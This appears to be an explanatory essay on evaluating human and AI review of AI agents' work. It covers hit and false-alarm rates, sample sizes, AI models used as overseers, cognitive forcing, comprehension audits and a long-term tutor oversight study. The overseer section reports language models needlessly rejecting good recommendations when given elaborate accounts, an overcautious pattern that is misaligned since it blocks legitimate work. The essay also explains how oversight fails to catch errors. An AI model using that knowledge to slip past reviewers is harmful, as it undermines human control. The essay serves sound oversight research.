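A single accuracy figure combines two abilities that a designer needs to see separately. The *hit rate* H is the share of faulty runs that reviewers reject. The *false-alarm rate* F is the share of sound runs that they reject. In an invented test, reviewers judge 20 faulty and 20 sound runs with each of two interfaces:

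| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs rejected (H) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Sound runs rejected (F) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% |

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, turns the two rates into two other numbers:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. *Sensitivity* (d′) measures how well reviewers tell faulty runs from sound ones. The *criterion* (c) measures how ready they are to reject, and a lower c means they reject more runs. Interface A has a d′ of 1.53 and a c of 0.51, while B has a d′ of 1.37 and a c of −0.16. B's reviewers catch more errors because they reject more runs of both kinds, even though they are slightly worse at telling them apart.

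B could still be the better choice. If 100 of 1,000 runs are faulty, reviewers using B miss 20 faulty runs instead of 40, but they reject 270 sound runs instead of 90. That is nine extra rejections for each extra error caught, so B is better only if missing an error does more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a sound run. That may be true for a drug study but probably isn't for a weekly sales chart.

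The designer should also report the hit rate for each kind of error, because an overall rate can hide large differences between them. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) did this for AI systems that looked for errors injected into scientific papers. On astrophysics papers, the coding agent Claude Code with a structured procedure caught 61% of errors overall, but it caught 91% of numerical errors and only 27% of citation errors.

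### Why 12 people settle little

In the final Magentic-UI study, 37 of 48 judgements were correct with the new interface and 35 of 48 with the other. If we treat all 96 judgements as independent, the difference is 4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −13 to +21, so the new interface could improve accuracy greatly or reduce it considerably. A study of this size would usually detect an improvement only if accuracy rose from 73% to about 94%.

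Sensitivity is just as unstable. With no false alarms, z(F) is infinite, so researchers usually add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. For the pooled judgements, this correction gives a d′ of 1.38 with the ordinary interface and 2.15 with the new one. This large difference comes entirely from the same two rejected answers.

Suppose a designer hopes to raise the share of errors caught from 60% to 70%. The number of judgements needed for each interface is

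n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.6, p₂ is 0.7 and p̄ is their average, 0.65. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false discovery to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The result is about 356 independent judgements of faulty runs per interface.

Each participant in the final Magentic-UI study judged two wrong answers per interface. At that rate, 356 judgements would require 178 people. Longer sessions would require fewer people but more judgements, because judgements by the same person aren't independent. For example, if each person judges four faulty runs on only one interface, and any two of their judgements have a correlation of 0.1, the designer needs 1 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.3 times as many judgements, or about 463 from 116 people per interface. Having the same people use both interfaces usually reduces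 the numbers further, because differences in skill partly cancel out.

The number of different runs matters too. Having a thousand people judge the same eight runs would show precisely how the interfaces compare on those runs, but little about how they compare on others.

Most teams can't find 178 pharmacologists, but they can still use small studies to discover problems, such as the "reasonable process" trap, or to detect very large effects. They could also combine results from several hospitals or companies that use the same seeded runs. But a study of 12 people shouldn't be the basis for claiming that an interface does or doesn't improve oversight.

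### How accounts of procedure affect AI overseers

Because human reviewers are scarce, many organisations have a second AI check the first one's work, often alongside the first AI's account of how it did the work. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested the worry that an impressive account will make the second AI too trusting. The five language models it used as overseers were too distrustful instead.

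Each of 19 tasks asked for a restaurant that met several requirements, such as a low price and good service. The overseer saw the candidates, some customer reviews and another AI's recommendation, which was either right or failed exactly one requirement. When the recommendation was wrong, one of the reviews always exposed the error. Chen and colleagues varied the account of how the AI had reached its recommendation. The overseer saw no account, a short summary, a detailed walk through every requirement, or a detailed account in which the AI also claimed to have double-checked one requirement. When the recommendation was wrong, the requirement it claimed to have double-checked was the one the restaurant failed to meet.

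The table shows the results from about half of the 4,551 judgements, in which the reviews had no label saying which restaurant they described.

| Account of procedure | Faulty recommendations rejected | Good recommendations rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Short | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with the claimed double check | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

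The reviewers caught nearly every error regardless of the account they were given. But they rejected more good work when the account was more elaborate, apparently because each added claim gave them more to check. In Chen and colleagues' example of 1,000 recommendations, half of them faulty, a detailed account prevents 7 missed errors but causes 105 more false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a missed error is more than 15 times as harmful as a false alarm.

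Some of this caution was sensible, since an overseer who can't tell which restaurant a review describes has good reason not to approve a recommendation. When Chen and colleagues labelled the reviews, the odds of rejecting good recommendations fell by about two thirds. But the effect of elaborate accounts persisted in three of the five models. With labelled reviews, Qwen3-Next-80B rejected 25% of them when given no account and 65% when given the most elaborate one. It was almost as confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation as when it rightly accepted one. The accounts had little effect on the two Claude Opus models.

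The results don't show what would happen with hidden errors, because the evidence against every faulty recommendation was in plain view. They also don't cover human reviewers. In the Magentic-UI studies, a sensible-looking process led people to approve too much. For the overnight run, it is probably safest to give an AI overseer the patient table, the scripts and the request first, and the agent's account later or not at all. Before relying on any overseer, the designer should test it on work known to be good as well as on work with seeded errors.

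### Making reviewers think before they approve

*Overreliance* means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. *Cognitive forcing* tries to reduce it by making people think before they can continue. For example, an interface can have reviewers give their own judgement before they see the AI's, or explain why the AI might be wrong.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tried this with 214 people doing writing tasks. An AI produced a plan and a draft. Some participants had to answer short questions about the plan before they could review the draft. One set asked what the plan assumed, and another asked how the result would change if a key step were different. Some participants got both sets and some got neither.

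The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without making the work more mentally demanding. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so a designer who had only asked for their opinions would have chosen the less effective questions. Using both sets seemed not to help and may have done harm.

Ghosh and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Buçinca and others, in which cognitive forcing reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did. But people often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing increased overreliance, and mentions "alert fatigue" in doctors, who stop paying attention when they see too many warnings.

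Asking for the reviewer's judgement first also lets the interface record whether the AI changed the reviewer's mind. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) looks at cases where a person first disagreed with an AI, and measures separately how often people then accepted correct and incorrect advice. It also reports that combining independent judgements by people and AI improves accuracy. The AI's advice adds nothing to such a combination if the person has already adopted it.

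For a 400-step run, the interface can ask in advance only about the few decisions that matter most, such as which patients to exclude and which scoring rule to use. At a minute per question, those two would take two minutes, while asking at each of the 78 steps in the middle layer would take over an hour. By the twentieth question, the pharmacologist would probably be typing anything just to dismiss it.

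### Comprehension audits

All these measures concern the reviewer's verdict, but an organisation may also want to know whether anyone understands the work it has approved. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes testing this directly at companies that use AI to develop AI.

An independent auditor selects a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and studies it in advance. The people responsible for the work get short notice of a meeting. The meeting resembles an oral exam and might last up to 90 minutes. They explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display files, but not to answer questions. At least one person must be able to answer adequately about each important aspect of the work. Nobody has to explain a neural network's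 behavior beyond what the field already understands.

The result is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company has to stop releasing anything that depends on the work until someone can show that they understand it. A team can lose its permission to release anything after repeated failures. The people who took part should face no punishment, or they would have a strong reason to hide what they don't know.

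Auditors need to examine only a sample. If a share f of all work would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 10% of cases are failures, 22 audits have a 90% chance of finding at least one. If 5% are, the same chance requires 45 audits. The audits still take a lot of time. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a three-month pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting the auditors' initial training. That is roughly 45 auditor hours and 7 staff hours per audit.

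Nobody has yet tried the procedure at an AI company, and the grading rules are untested. Good auditors would need to be experts in the field, and there are few who don't depend on the companies for work or access. A pass doesn't mean the work is right, because under the rules errors of scientific judgement aren't failures of comprehension. The pharmacologist could correctly explain why the agent dropped 212 patients and still be wrong to allow it.

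Bodkin and colleagues support their case with data from open-source AI projects, where human reviewers wrote 64% fewer comments per line of AI-assisted code by June 2026 than in early 2024. Each line gets less human attention, but this may not mean that reviewers have become less attentive. Regular contributors typically submitted almost three times as much code over the same period, so reviewers may be writing about as many comments as before, spread over far more lines.

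A designer can apply this idea on a small scale by having the interface hide the run after some approvals and ask the reviewer to explain which patients the result covers and what would reverse it. Reviewers who can't answer probably based their approval on the front page rather than the analysis.

### What three months of real oversight showed

In a one-hour study, people know that someone is watching and the task is new to them, while real reviewers may do the same job every week for years. In interviews before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues heard from people who checked an AI's work carefully at first and stopped after it had repeatedly done well. An experiment with eight tasks can easily miss this change in behavior.

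*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz et al., 2026) followed eight university tutors for three months. An AI assistant helped 159 students with statistics exercises, and each tutor had to review at least five of its conversations a week and comment on its behaviour. The workload was manageable, but the tutors found the work repetitive and didn't know whether their comments had any effect. One tutor called it "time-consuming for the wrong reasons".

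The tutors also had no shared standard for what counted as an error. One realised that they had treated something as a problem in one conversation and seen it the opposite way in another. Faas and colleagues argue that no interface can fix this, because someone responsible for the assistant has to decide how it should behave. A test with seeded errors also needs an agreed standard. If two pharmacologists disagree about whether dropping the 212 patients is a mistake, the hit rate for that error can't show whether the interface helps reviewers find errors.

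After about two months, Faas and colleagues made six changes. The tutors liked a filter for choosing which conversations to review and a page for sharing interesting ones with each other. They also valued comments on their reviews, but wanted them more often. They made less use of features for saving conversations for later and messaging students. The sixth change updated the assistant's instructions to reflect the tutors' earlier comments. This helped the tutors see a purpose in their work, but the instructions were updated only once, and the tutors remained unsure whether their later comments mattered.

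The study was small, the tutors had only about three weeks with the new interface, and nobody measured how many of the assistant's errors the tutors caught. It does suggest that a longer test should track whether reviewers get bored, whether their standards drift, and whether they invent workarounds, as these tutors did when they shared anonymised conversations through private channels before the official page existed.

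A long test could seed occasional errors into everyday work. Reviewers should know that this happens, though not when, and the software must remove each error before anyone uses the result. Reviewers could learn soon afterwards whether they had caught the error, which would give them some of the feedback the tutors lacked. But such a test is slow. If eight people each review five runs a week for 12 weeks, and 5% of the runs contain a seeded error, the test produces 24 judgements of faulty runs, as many as the final Magentic-UI study collected for each interface.
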